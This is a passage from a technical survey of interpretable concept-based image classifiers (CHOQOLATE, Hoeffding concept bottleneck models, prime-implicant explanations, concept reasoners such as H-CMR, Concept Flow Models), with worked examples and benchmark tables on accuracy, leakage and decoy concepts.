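A user can remove a concept from a trained CHOQOLATE model by setting every first-layer weight that involves it to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. *CHOQOLATE* tests this on two datasets with misleading correlations. In Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, and the removed concepts include "sea", "lake" and "trees". In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender, and the removed concepts include "beard" and "lipstick". The worst group is the combination of class and background (in Waterbirds) or class and gender (in CelebA) with the lowest accuracy.

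| | Waterbirds, all | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, all | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.56% | 46.51% | 89.21% | 23.89% |
| Concepts removed after training | 89.52% | 68.26% | 92.44% | 37.78% |
| Concepts left out from the start | 88.42% | 60.28% | 91.81% | 32.22% |
| Group-DRO | 82.09% | 67.34% | 85.54% | 47.22% |

Removing the concepts after training worked about as well as never including them. Group-DRO, an established method that needs group labels and retraining, did better for the worst group in CelebA. The worst-group results after removal had standard deviations of 10 to 12 points, so small differences mean little. The experimenters knew which concepts to remove because of how the datasets were built, but a user may not know this.

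The Shapley values can't predict what such an edit does. Take a node that computes

0.4 · hooked bill + 0.6 · min(webbed feet, lake).

The Shapley values are 0.4 for "hooked bill" and 0.3 each for "webbed feet" and "lake". Removing "lake" deletes the whole min term, so the share of "webbed feet" drops to zero and "hooked bill" gets everything. A reader who saw only the Shapley values might instead expect 57% for "hooked bill" and 43% for "webbed feet", which would be correct if the node had used "webbed feet" and "lake" as separate terms with weights of 0.3. The Shapley values would be the same in both cases.

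### No evidence from absence

Because no weight is negative, raising a concept's score can never lower a node's value or a class's score. This property is called monotonicity. As in LaBo, it means that no concept can count against a class. The model also can't express "exactly one of these two concepts", since adding the second concept would have to lower the score.

The explanations can therefore cite concepts only as evidence in favor of a class. If a picture shows no ears, the scores for "cat" and "dog" may stay low enough for "car" to score highest, but "no ears" can't appear among the reasons for "car". The paper acknowledges this limit and leaves negative contributions to future work. Non-linear tree-based heads and heads that use explicit logical rules can treat a concept's absence as evidence.

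## Non-linear effects of concepts: Hoeffding concept bottleneck models

In a linear head, raising a concept's score from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the class score as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption of a constant effect is often wrong. In their fitted curves, raising a concept's score typically has little effect when the score is low, a large effect around some threshold and little effect above it.

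A linear head gives each concept a single weight, so it can't capture a non-linear effect. Bénard and colleagues argue that it compensates by using concepts that are unrelated to the class but whose scores happen to correct the error. Their Hoeffding concept bottleneck model (HCBM) gives each concept a curve instead of a weight.

### An irrelevant concept that improves the fit

A simulation with two concepts illustrates the problem. The first concept's score, g₁, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The class score is zero until g₁ reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 5:

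class score = 10 · max(0, g₁ − 0.5).

The second concept has no effect on the class, but its score depends on the first:

g₂ = max(0, 1 − 2g₁).

This is interconcept leakage, because g₂ carries information about g₁. Bénard and colleagues added a little noise to the class score and to g₂, drew 1,000 examples, and fitted three models.

| Model | Share of the variance explained |
|---|---|
| Linear, first concept only | 0.80 |
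| Linear, both concepts | 0.94 |
| Curves, both concepts | 0.99 |

The second concept helps the linear model because, without noise, the class score is exactly 10g₁ + 5g₂ − 5. If g₁ is 0.2 and g₂ is 0.6, their contributions are 2 and 3, so g₂ comes first in the list. Noise makes the fitted weights smaller but doesn't change the order at these scores. The list correctly describes the linear head, but the class doesn't depend on g₂. When the model could use curves, the curve for g₂ was almost flat at zero.

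### From boosted trees to curves

HCBM starts from CLIP scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, as in CHOQOLATE. For each class, it then trains an XGBoost model to separate that class from all the others. The model is a sum of small decision trees, 100 by default, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. Each tree splits on conditions such as "the score for on-ramps is above 0.6", so it can represent thresholds easily, but people can't read a sum of 100 trees.

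The Hoeffding decomposition, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, rewrites such a model as a sum of simpler functions:

f(g) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(gⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(gⱼ, gₖ) + …

The first sum has one curve per concept, the second has one function per pair, and larger groups follow. Many sums of this form give the same total, because we could move part of a curve into a pair function. The decomposition settles on one of them by requiring, for every group of concepts J and every smaller group I inside it,

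E[f_J(g_J) | g_I] = 0.

For a single concept, this means its curve averages zero over all images. For a pair, the function must average zero over the images that share any given score for either concept. A pair function therefore contains only what the single-concept curves can't express.

The decomposition is hard to calculate when the inputs are correlated. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) relies on the fact that a tree's output is constant between thresholds. These thresholds divide each input's range into intervals. The algorithm assigns a number to each interval, or to each combination of intervals for a pair of inputs. It finds by least squares the numbers that best reproduce the tree and satisfy the averaging condition, then adds up the results for all the trees. On nine public datasets, the curves and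 pair functions together left at most 3% of the variance unexplained.

HCBM keeps only the functions that vary enough across images:

Var(f_J) > α · Var(f).

A larger α keeps fewer functions, so designers choose it to reach a target NEC, the average number of concepts per class.

Most of the remaining curves should only rise or only fall, since a beak is evidence either for a class or against it. To find the direction, Bénard and colleagues sort the images by concept score and add up the curve's rises and falls. They force the curve to increase if rises make up more than 80% of the total movement, force it to decrease if rises make up less than 20%, and otherwise leave it unconstrained. They then retrain the trees with only the selected concepts and these constraints.

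Finally, they shift each curve to start at zero, so a contribution measures the effect of a concept compared with its lowest score in the training data. Concepts can count against a class, which CHOQOLATE doesn't allow.

### How long should the list be?

Any fixed length for a list of top concepts is arbitrary, and a list that is too short can be the same for two different predictions. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an example with two species of penguin. A prototype-based network compares a photograph with stored image parts, called prototypes, and here it combines the similarities linearly. One photograph has a similarity of 8 to a royal penguin's beak and at most 3 to any other prototype, and the network predicts "royal penguin" by 115 to 47. Another has the same similarity of 8 to the royal beak, but also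 6 and 7 to an emperor penguin's beak and neck patch, so the network predicts "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115. A list with only the most similar prototype would show the royal beak both times. Ranking prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class would avoid this problem, but would not show how many entries are enough.

HCBM uses prime implicants to decide. A prime implicant is a set of concepts whose scores guarantee the prediction whatever the other scores are, and which loses this guarantee if we remove any member. To find one, take the predicted class and one rival, and let dⱼ be the difference between their curves for concept j. If that concept's score changed to the worst possible value, the predicted class's lead would shrink by

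hⱼ = dⱼ(gⱼ) − min dⱼ(z),

where z runs from 0 to 1. A set of concepts is sufficient against this rival if the hⱼ of all the concepts outside the set add up to less than the lead.

Suppose a model with three concepts labels a satellite picture "highway", the rivals are "river" and "residential", and the constants are zero.

| Concept | Lead over river | Lowest possible | Possible loss | Lead over residential | Lowest possible | Possible loss |
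|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| On-ramps | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Bridges | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2.6 | | | 3.0 | | |

The search starts with the closest competing class, "river", and ranks the concepts by how much each could reduce the lead. "Lane markings" ranks first and is sufficient against "river", because the other two concepts could reduce the lead of 2.6 by at most 2.3. Against "residential", however, they could reduce the lead by 3.8, which is more than the 3.0 available. The search therefore adds "on-ramps", leaving only "bridges" to vary, which could reduce the lead by at most 0.3.

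The last step is to try deleting each concept in turn. Without "lane markings", the possible losses are 2.5 against "river" and 0.7 against "residential", both smaller than the leads. The prime implicant therefore contains only "on-ramps", although "lane markings" contributes most to the lead over the closest competing class.

Unlike contributions, prime implicants can show which concepts are enough to keep a prediction. Suppose x and y are 1 when two concepts are present and 0 when they are absent, and the lead is x + y − 0.5 in one head and x + y − 1.5 in another. If both concepts are present, each contributes 1 in either head. But either concept alone is enough to keep the first head's prediction, so a prime implicant contains one concept, while the second head's prediction requires both. A reader shown only one sufficient concept still can't tell that the other would also have been enough.

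*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that would have to change to alter the prediction. In the highway example, "on-ramps" alone is such a set, since its worst score would reduce the margin over "residential" by 3.5.

### A guarantee can still be long

For one highway picture from EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes, HCBM used seven concepts for the highway score. Four belonged to the prime implicant: on-ramps, bridges, lane markings, and docks. Docks count against highways, so their low score helped secure the prediction. "Natural and organic growth patterns" lowered the highway score by 4.70 but wasn't in the implicant, because the prediction would have stayed the same even at that concept's worst value.

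The four concepts account for only the part of the guarantee that concerns the highway score. A sufficient set must also keep other classes from scoring higher, so it may include concepts that affect only those classes. On EuroSAT, with an NEC of 10, the implicant included an average of 4.7 concepts per class, or 47 class-concept pairs over the ten classes, although some classes share concepts. The curves don't make implicants shorter in general. The linear head's average on EuroSAT was similar, at 4.8. HCBM needed fewer concepts than the linear head on Waterbirds (5.0 vs. 9.2) but more on ImageNet (4.6 vs. 3.5).

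In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) look for prime implicants in ordinary networks, using the units that feed the last layer as concepts. They start with all the units and remove any that the guarantee doesn't need. The units have no names, so the method shows the selected ones together as a heatmap. The last layer must be linear and the activations must have known limits, so Hoarau and colleagues use a function that keeps the activations between 0 and 1.

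The result depends on the order in which units are removed. For a classifier of cats, dogs and birds with 512 units, removing units in their original order left 434 on average. Removing them in increasing order of total protection against all rivals left 372. The best rule, which at each step removes the unit that leaves the largest worst-case lead, left 354, or 69% of the units, but took about 50 times as long. None of these rules is certain to find the smallest set. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) explains that finding the smallest set is generally harder than finding one with no unnecessary members.

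HCBM's explanations are shorter mainly because its head uses few concepts. OPTIMUS-Prime's guarantee applies only to the units' activations, so another picture with the same highlighted pixels could have different activations and get a different prediction.

Implicants are long partly because the guarantee covers combinations of values that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes an income classifier whose prediction for one man depends on his education, occupation, marital status and relationship (listed as "husband"). The explanation needs all four if they can vary freely. But every husband in the data is married, so marital status can be dropped. HCBM likewise lets "forest floor" and "densely wooded areas" take their worst values independently, even if no real picture has that combination.

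Ruling out impossible combinations can cause the opposite problem. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier uses only the first of two features, but the first is always absent when the second is. The absence of the second feature then guarantees the prediction and counts as a minimal explanation, although the classifier ignores that feature. Cooper and Amgoud solve this by preferring explanations that cover more of the possible inputs.

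### Accuracy and decoy concepts

Bénard and colleagues compared HCBM with sparse linear heads that used the same CLIP scores and had the same NEC. In a separate test, they added a decoy for each concept, made by copying the concept's scores, capping the highest 20% at a fixed level and adding noise. The table gives the class-averaged accuracy without decoys and the share of selected concepts that were decoys when decoys were available, both as percentages.

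| Dataset (classes) | Linear, NEC 5 | HCBM, NEC 5 | Linear, NEC 10 | HCBM, NEC 10 | Decoys, linear, NEC 5 | Decoys, HCBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (2) | 57.5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 78 | 0 |
| xView (3) | 90.6 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 59 | 0 |
| EuroSAT (10) | 83.0 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 50 | 0 |
| RESISC (45) | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 42 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 72.8 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 35 | 1.4 |
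| CUB (200) | 44.1 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 72 | 24 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 41.2 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 72 | 3.8 |

HCBM's accuracy advantage is largest when each class has few concepts, and it mostly shrinks or disappears at an NEC of 10. On CUB, which has only about 30 training images per species, the linear head was more accurate at both NEC levels. The gap on ImageNet may partly reflect a weak baseline, since Label-free CBM did almost as well as HCBM there with a linear head and an NEC of 5, though on a different backbone. HCBM's explanations are also harder to read at equal NEC, because they use curves instead of weights.

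In the decoy test, half of the candidates were decoys, so about 50% of the concepts selected at random would be decoys. The linear head did clearly worse than that on three datasets. This is probably because a decoy's score levels off at the top, as many of the fitted curves do, which makes it a better input for a linear head than the original score. A tree can create the same plateau itself, so it gains nothing from the decoy. The test therefore suits HCBM particularly well. When the decoys were instead noisy squares of the original scores, they made up 12% of the linear head's selections on Waterbirds and 78% on RESISC, compared with 4% and 20% of HCBM's.

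Curves alone don't guarantee this protection. Bénard and colleagues also tried explainable boosting machines, a common method that fits one curve per input in a different way. With an NEC of 5, decoys made up 1.2% of the concepts this method selected on EuroSAT but 40% on Waterbirds.

The models also selected irrelevant concepts when there were no decoys. On EuroSAT, the linear head treated "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "sea and lake". HCBM did not, but it used "often found in grasslands and meadows" for the same class. On CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues counted 13 clearly irrelevant positive concepts in the linear model and five in HCBM. Their standard was lenient, since HCBM's list includes "brains" and "lubber's hole" (part of a sailing ship) for cars, "ruminant" for birds, "syrinx" (a bird's vocal organ) for deer, and "pennon" and "gymnastic apparatus" for trucks.

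Setting the contributions of the irrelevant concepts to zero lowered the linear model's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, and HCBM's from 96.2% to 95.1%. This comparison gives HCBM an advantage because fewer of its concepts were removed. A more convincing test used photographs of beds, which appeared mostly with cats in training and with dogs in testing. When Bénard and colleagues removed the misleading "cat" concept, the linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while HCBM's fell from 87% to 82%.

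However, removing concepts from HCBM can reduce its accuracy. On Waterbirds, zeroing the background concepts lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 61.4%. Retraining with only the bird-related concepts raised it to 72.7%.

### Explaining an object detector

The xView dataset consists of satellite images in which some cars cover only a few pixels. Bénard and colleagues trained an RTMDet detector to draw boxes around vehicles, aircraft and boats, then fitted HCBM to the detector's class scores for each box. They used a close crop of each object and one ten times as wide and high, so the 73 concepts cover both the object and its surroundings. Names such as "wheels" would be useless at this resolution, so many concepts describe simple shapes. For one car, the main evidence was the surrounding road and a "white blurry shape on darker background".

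With an NEC of 5, HCBM explained 76% of the variance in the detector's scores for vehicles, 72% for aircraft and 65% for boats, compared with 41%, 52% and 40% for a linear head. Averaged over the classes, HCBM matched the detector's predicted class 90% of the time and the linear head 67%. With an NEC of 10, HCBM matched it 93% of the time and the linear head 88%.

Unlike M-CBM's head, this one learned from the original network's outputs, so it provides better evidence about that network. But the detector never computes these concepts, and even with ten per class, the model leaves 20% to 27% of the variance in the detector's scores unexplained. The model also explains only the class the detector assigns to an object, not the location it predicts.

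### What the proof requires

Bénard and colleagues prove that irrelevant concepts drop out of the exact decomposition. They define the relevant concepts as the smallest set whose scores predict the class as well as all the scores together. This definition doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so a "bird pizza" score that detects cardinals would count as relevant. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that HCBM can still suffer from this kind of leakage.

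The proof also assumes that the joint density of the concept scores stays between two positive constants over all combinations of scores, so every combination must be possible. This can't hold if there are more concepts than the 768 numbers in a CLIP vector, because some scores can then be calculated exactly from others. Bénard and colleagues point out that RESISC, with 2,250 concepts, and ImageNet, with 4,751, violate the condition.

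Smaller lists can also come close to violating the condition. If almost no picture scores high for "densely wooded areas" and low for "forest floor", the lower constant is close to zero. One of Bénard's guarantees, on how well the estimated functions stay separate, has the square of that constant in the denominator, so it becomes very weak. The experiments don't follow the theory closely. HCBM selected few decoys on ImageNet, where the condition fails, and many on CUB, whose original list of 723 concepts is short enough to meet the size requirement.

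Bénard and colleagues also call the selection causal if there are no hidden confounders, which are unlisted factors that affect both a concept score and the class score. In their simulation, g₁ is a confounder for g₂, and the method can discard g₂ only because g₁ is on the list. If a designer had left out g₁, g₂ alone could have explained up to about 60% of the variance, and HCBM would have kept it as evidence against the class. No list of phrases is likely to cover everything that affects both CLIP's scores and the class.

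The formal result behind the word "causal" shows which inputs the tree uses, but not what causes what in the photographs. Bénard proves that the decomposition of a tree gives an input no function exactly when that input also has a Shapley value of zero, in a particular version of Shapley values where the other inputs vary independently.

### Are curves for single concepts enough?

HCBM used only single-concept curves in all the experiments. Bénard and colleagues report that allowing interactions changed neither the accuracy nor the size of the implicants, because no pair function varied enough to be selected. They find this unsurprising when there are hundreds of concepts and only ten places to fill. But 100 concepts form 4,950 pairs, whose combined effect could matter even if each pair's effect is too small for it to be selected.

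We can see what the curves leave out by decomposing simple rules. Let x and y again be 1 or 0, each with probability one half and independently of each other:

- Both needed: xy = 1/4 + ½(x − ½) + ½(y − ½) + (x − ½)(y − ½)
- Either suffices: x + y − xy = 3/4 + ½(x − ½) + ½(y − ½) − (x − ½)(y − ½)
- Exactly one: x + y − 2xy = 1/2 − 2(x − ½)(y − ½)

The first two rules have identical single-concept parts, so we can't use those curves to tell them apart, just as we couldn't use Shapley values. For "exactly one", the curves are flat, so selecting concepts based on them would discard both.

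Correlation makes interactions harder to recognise. Bénard works out the decomposition for the product of two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.5. Each variable gets the curve 0.4(x² − 1), although neither has an effect of its own. The two curves account for 64% of the product's variance, compared with none if the variables are independent. They can be badly wrong for a single case. If the variables are 2 and −1, the product is −2, but the curves and the constant add up to 1.7. A curve therefore depends on which combinations are common in the data as well as on how the model computes its output.

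The size of an interaction also depends on the decomposition method. In a model of California house prices, the interaction between longitude and latitude accounted for 4% of the variance in Bénard's decomposition and 16% in one based on Shapley values.

Bénard and colleagues suggest adding a concept to represent an interaction, such as "red crest and black mask" for a cardinal. The designer would first have to know which concepts interact, and CLIP would have to score the phrase highly only when both features are present.

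## Logical rules over concepts: Sudoku boards and concept reasoners

Neither a curve for each concept nor a Shapley value can show whether two concepts are both needed or either suffices. The effect of this omission is easiest to see in a task whose rule is known. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built two such tasks in *Measuring What Matters*, one with Sudoku boards and one with cartoon robots. Other researchers have built models that output a logical rule with each prediction.

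### Twenty-seven conditions, all required

A completed Sudoku board is valid if every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. That gives 27 yes-or-no concepts, such as "row 5 is correct", and the board is valid only if all of them hold:

valid = row₁ · … · row₉ · column₁ · … · column₉ · block₁ · … · block₉.

Each concept is 1 or 0, so a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

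The rule treats all 27 concepts alike, so each has a Shapley value of 1/27. The values would be the same if satisfying any one constraint were enough to make the board valid, so they don't show that a single violation makes it invalid.

A linear head can compute this rule. Give every concept a weight of 1, set the constant to −26.5, and call the board valid if the total is positive. Now take a valid board and swap two digits that share a column and a block. This breaks two rows, and the total falls from 0.5 to −1.5. The list of contributions starts with 25 satisfied constraints at 1 each and ends with the two broken rows at 0. The sum is correct, but the two concepts that made the board invalid come last. (Standardised scores would help here, because a broken row would then have a negative contribution.)

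### The cost of small errors

Suppose each of the 27 concept predictions is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. For a valid board, all 27 are right with probability 0.99²⁷, or about 76%, so a model that applies the exact rule rejects about 24% of valid boards. It accepts at most 1 in 10,000 invalid boards, because an invalid board breaks at least two constraints and the model would have to miss all of them.

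Skirzyński and colleagues measured the model's errors on pictures of boards with printed starting digits, handwritten answers and small pencilled candidates. At 50 pixels per cell, the model got 97.5% of the concepts right, and 25% of boards had at least one wrong concept. If the errors were independent, about 50% of boards would have had one, but the errors cluster, partly because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. At 10 pixels per cell, the model got 92.3% of the concepts right, and 59% of boards had an error. Half of the boards were valid, and the errors made about a fifth of these look invalid at the higher resolution and more than half at the lower one.

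### A head that counts failures

The main experiments didn't give the models the rule. The standard concept bottleneck model learned a linear head from examples, but the head did not learn a strict "and". Given the true value of every concept, it gave a board with two broken constraints a 0.89 probability of being valid, falling to 0.77 with three and 0.54 with four. Each additional broken constraint lowers the log-odds by about one, so the head roughly counts broken constraints. The penalty on large weights probably contributes, since a strict "and" needs large weights to produce a steep drop at the first broken constraint.

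Even so, the concept model did far better than a black box when Skirzyński and colleagues let both models leave uncertain boards to a person and aimed for 99% accuracy on the rest. The concept model decided 80% of the boards by itself at the higher resolution and 59% at the lower, compared with 2.6% and 4.3% for the black box. The researchers suggest that learning the constraints and the rule separately is easier than learning everything at once. The concept model also had an advantage from its design, which groups the recognised digits by row, column and block from the start. The black box received the same digits but had to discover these groups from 600 training boards.

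A person could also check individual concepts on the boards the model left undecided. Checking up to three per board raised the share it decided from 80% to 84%, and checking as many as needed raised it to 88.5%. But 42% of the undecided boards would have stayed undecided even with all 27 concepts verified, because uncertainty remained about how the head should combine them.

Designers who know the rule can use it as the head. In a separate test with 30% of the training labels flipped, this fixed head lost no accuracy, while a learned head lost about five points and a black-box model lost about twenty.

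### Robots with and without knees

The second task is to sort robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts, using a rule that Skirzyński and colleagues control. In the main version, a robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. Every robot also loses 16.5 points. The further the total is above zero, the more likely the robot is a Glorp.

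This rule is additive, so a list of contributions suits it well, but a concept near the bottom of the list can still determine the type. A robot with pointy feet, a closed mouth, a round head and elbows scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp, but adding knees lowers the score to −1.5 and makes it almost certainly a Drent.

The model's best list has seven concepts and leaves out elbows. Knees have the smallest weight of the seven. They also needed correcting most often, because the model's predictions of whether they were present in its small pictures were only guesses. The black box classified 88% of robots correctly. The table gives the concept model's accuracy in per cent, with corrections taken from the true values.

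| Concepts | No corrections | Up to one per robot | All concepts on uncertain robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven from the rule | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Specific foot shapes instead of "pointy feet" | 77.6 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| The same, with labels from CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 53.6 |

In the second row, the list covers only the six foot shapes in the training data, while the test robots have ten. For a robot with a new shape, all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent, but none of them records whether its feet are pointy, and no combination of the listed concepts can make up for the missing one. After all the corrections, the model was right for 77% of robots with new foot shapes and 92% of the others.

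The third row shows leakage. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points. It fell by 14.7 points when they used the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding extra information in the scores.

Who made the corrections also mattered. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers produced 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The difference arose because the language model's answers about knees were guesses.

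Another version of the task uses the score

5 · closed mouth + 8 · pointy feet − 5 · knees + 2.

The total is negative only for a robot with an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so the formula amounts to a logical rule that a robot is a Drent if it has all three. Changing any one of them turns a Drent into a Glorp. Feet have the largest weight, but this doesn't show that they matter most to the decision, because every robot would still fall on the same side of zero if that weight were 5 instead of 8.

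### Writing a new rule for each input

If the combination is a logical rule, a model could output it directly. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work that derives logical formulas from a trained model's concept activations and predictions. A formula derived this way can give a different prediction from the model's. The Deep Concept Reasoner, introduced by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, avoids this problem by computing its prediction from the rule.

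For each concept, the model has a score between 0 and 1 and a vector with more detailed information. Two small networks per class read the vector. One decides whether the concept is relevant to the class, and the other whether the rule should require it to be present or absent. The model then applies the rule to the scores alone. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, the rule for a banana is

banana = not round and yellow,

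and softness is irrelevant.

The scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the model uses fuzzy logic. "Not" turns a score s into 1 − s, and "and" takes the smallest value. If a fruit scores 0.1 for "round" and 0.8 for "yellow", the rule "not round and yellow" gives min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. Only the lowest value affects the result, so a less round fruit would get the same score.

Another common version of fuzzy logic multiplies the values, which here gives 0.72. The difference grows with the length of the rule. If all 27 Sudoku constraints score 0.99, the minimum is 0.99 and the product is 0.76. Readers therefore need to know how the model calculates "and" as well as which concepts the rule joins.

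Rules can also become long. A setting controls their length, but by default the model keeps about half of the concepts if it assigns them equal relevance. For a concept list the size of CUB's, a rule would then have 56 conditions.

Barbiero and colleagues report accuracy up to 25% higher than that of other interpretable concept models on difficult benchmarks, and the model recovered some known rules. But the rule can change from one input to the next, because the networks that generate it use vectors computed from that input. A yellow banana might get the rule "not round and yellow", and a green one "not round and not yellow". Each rule is correct for its own picture. Barbiero and colleagues describe a whole class by joining such rules with "or", which in this case leaves only "not round". Yellow therefore appears in the explanation of a single banana even though the class doesn't depend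 on it.

*CLMN* (2025) describes a similar rule layer for text and predicts poor accuracy from the rules alone, because they don't make full use of the model's features.

### H-CMR: choosing from stored rules

A fixed set of rules is easier to check. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CMR, which learns a list of rules and uses a neural network, the selector, to choose one for each input. People can read the list before using the model, and software can prove statements about it. If every rule for "apple" requires "not blue", the model can never classify something as an apple while predicting "blue", whichever rule the selector picks.

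Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) extended rule-based prediction to the concepts themselves in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. Their model, H-CMR, can use a rule to predict a concept such as "black throat" from other concepts.

H-CMR stores a fixed number of rules for each concept, five for CUB and ten for the other datasets. In each rule, every other concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. The model learns these roles during training, along with an order of the concepts that prevents circular rules, such as predicting the throat from the crown and the crown from the throat. Some concepts have no conditions in any of their rules, and a neural network predicts these source concepts directly from the image.

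For a new image, the model works as follows:

1. It predicts the source concepts and computes a vector with further information about the image.
2. For the next concept in the order, the selector reads that vector and the concepts that appear in the stored rules, and gives each rule a probability.
3. The model checks each rule against the concepts predicted so far. A rule counts as 1 if all its conditions hold and as 0 otherwise.
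4. The new concept's probability is the average of these results, weighted by the selector's probabilities: P(concept) = Σ P(rule k) · result of rule k.
5. If that probability is above 50%, later rules treat the concept as present.

The model can predict classes in the same way. Debot and colleagues print two of the rules it learned for CUB:

- Black throat, if not yellow throat.
- Black throat, if black upperparts and not yellow throat and brown forehead.

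Suppose a bird has black upperparts, no yellow throat and no brown forehead, so the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0. If the selector assigns 80% to the first rule and 20% to the second, the model predicts an 80% probability that the throat is black. If it assigns 30% to the first and 70% to the second, that probability falls to 30% and the model predicts that the throat isn't black. The prediction changes even though the concepts and rules stay the same.

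H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as three other models on four datasets. When the researchers corrected concepts in an order taken from H-CMR's graph, its concept accuracy improved far more than that of a network that predicts concepts independently, because correcting one concept also improves H-CMR's predictions of others. It did as well as or better than two models that link concepts in other ways, though one of them did better on CUB when the corrections were in random order. These experiments measure accuracy on concepts and not on the final class, except for a task of adding two handwritten digits, in which H-CMR predicted the sum accurately even with few concepts.

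People can also write rules into the memory. For the digits, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that define 18 concepts in terms of 10 others, and the model stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels.

### When the selector makes the decision

Debot and colleagues prove that H-CMR can match any neural network classifier, whichever concepts it uses. The proof also exposes a weakness. It needs only one concept and two opposite rules, such as "cardinal if red crest" and "cardinal if no red crest". The selector can then produce any answer:

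| Red crest in the photograph | Rule selected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Cardinal if red crest | Cardinal |
| Present | Cardinal if no red crest | Not a cardinal |
| Absent | Cardinal if red crest | Not a cardinal |
| Absent | Cardinal if no red crest | Cardinal |

The model applies the rule correctly in every row, but the selector has determined the class using information that isn't in the rule. Debot and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 paper that with trivial rules like these, CMR's selector becomes "a proxy for y", the class.

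Both models discourage such rules during training. When an image belongs to the class, H-CMR's training favors rules that mention as many of the image's concepts as possible. Each concept that a rule ignores halves the rule's match with the image, although the training formula softens this penalty. Long, specific rules fit few images, which makes the trick in the table harder, but they also make the explanations longer. For example, one rule for "the first digit is 0" lists the other digits that it isn't. The preference doesn't apply to images outside the class, for which the selector can pick any rule that fails.

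A reader also can't tell from the selected rule what would happen if a concept changed. Correcting "red crest" changes the rule's result, but it can also make the selector choose a different rule. A rule chosen by H-CMR holds only as long as the selector keeps choosing it, unlike a prime implicant, which guarantees the prediction whatever the other concepts are. Statements are reliable only if they follow from every stored rule, as in the example with apples.

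Rounding each concept's score at 50% stops later rules from using information hidden in the exact scores, although the selector still receives such information through its vector. But rounding also treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, so a change from 0.49 to 0.51 can reverse a rule and every concept that depends on it.

Some of the learned rules describe what tends to appear together in the training images. On CIFAR-10, H-CMR predicts "hooves" from "long neck", and it predicts "a dock" from "a port" and "a tire". Debot and colleagues stress that the rules show how the model reasons, not what causes what.

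### A path through small bottlenecks

*Concept Flow Models* divides the decision into steps. It groups similar classes into a tree by clustering their average CLIP image vectors, and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. A small linear head there turns these concepts' scores into probabilities for the branches. A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned constant.

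For a picture of a cat, the model used "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose animals over vehicles. It then used "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, and two more whisker concepts to separate the cat from dogs and horses. A flat model's list of concepts for the same picture included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

Unlike an ordinary list of concepts, the path shows which choice each concept affected. It also makes concepts interact, since "pointed ears" hardly matters if the model has already given animals a probability near zero. Within each step, the concepts still add up as in any linear head.

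The predicted class may not be on the most likely branch at every step. Suppose the model assigns 55% probability to animals and 45% to vehicles, then splits the animal probability equally between "cat" and "dog" but gives 90% of the vehicle probability to "truck". If the constants are all 1, the model predicts "truck", which scores 0.405, while "cat" and "dog" each score 0.275.

The table compares this model with LaBo and shows the effect of using random words as concepts. Accuracies are in per cent. For each dataset, all models had the same total number of concepts. TinyImageNet is a set of small pictures in 200 classes.

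| Dataset | Tree | LaBo | Tree, random words | Flat model, random words | Concepts per class, tree | Concepts per class, LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 89.2 | 7 | 58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 55 | 184 |
| CUB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 109 | 358 |
| TinyImageNet | 70.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 92 | 369 |

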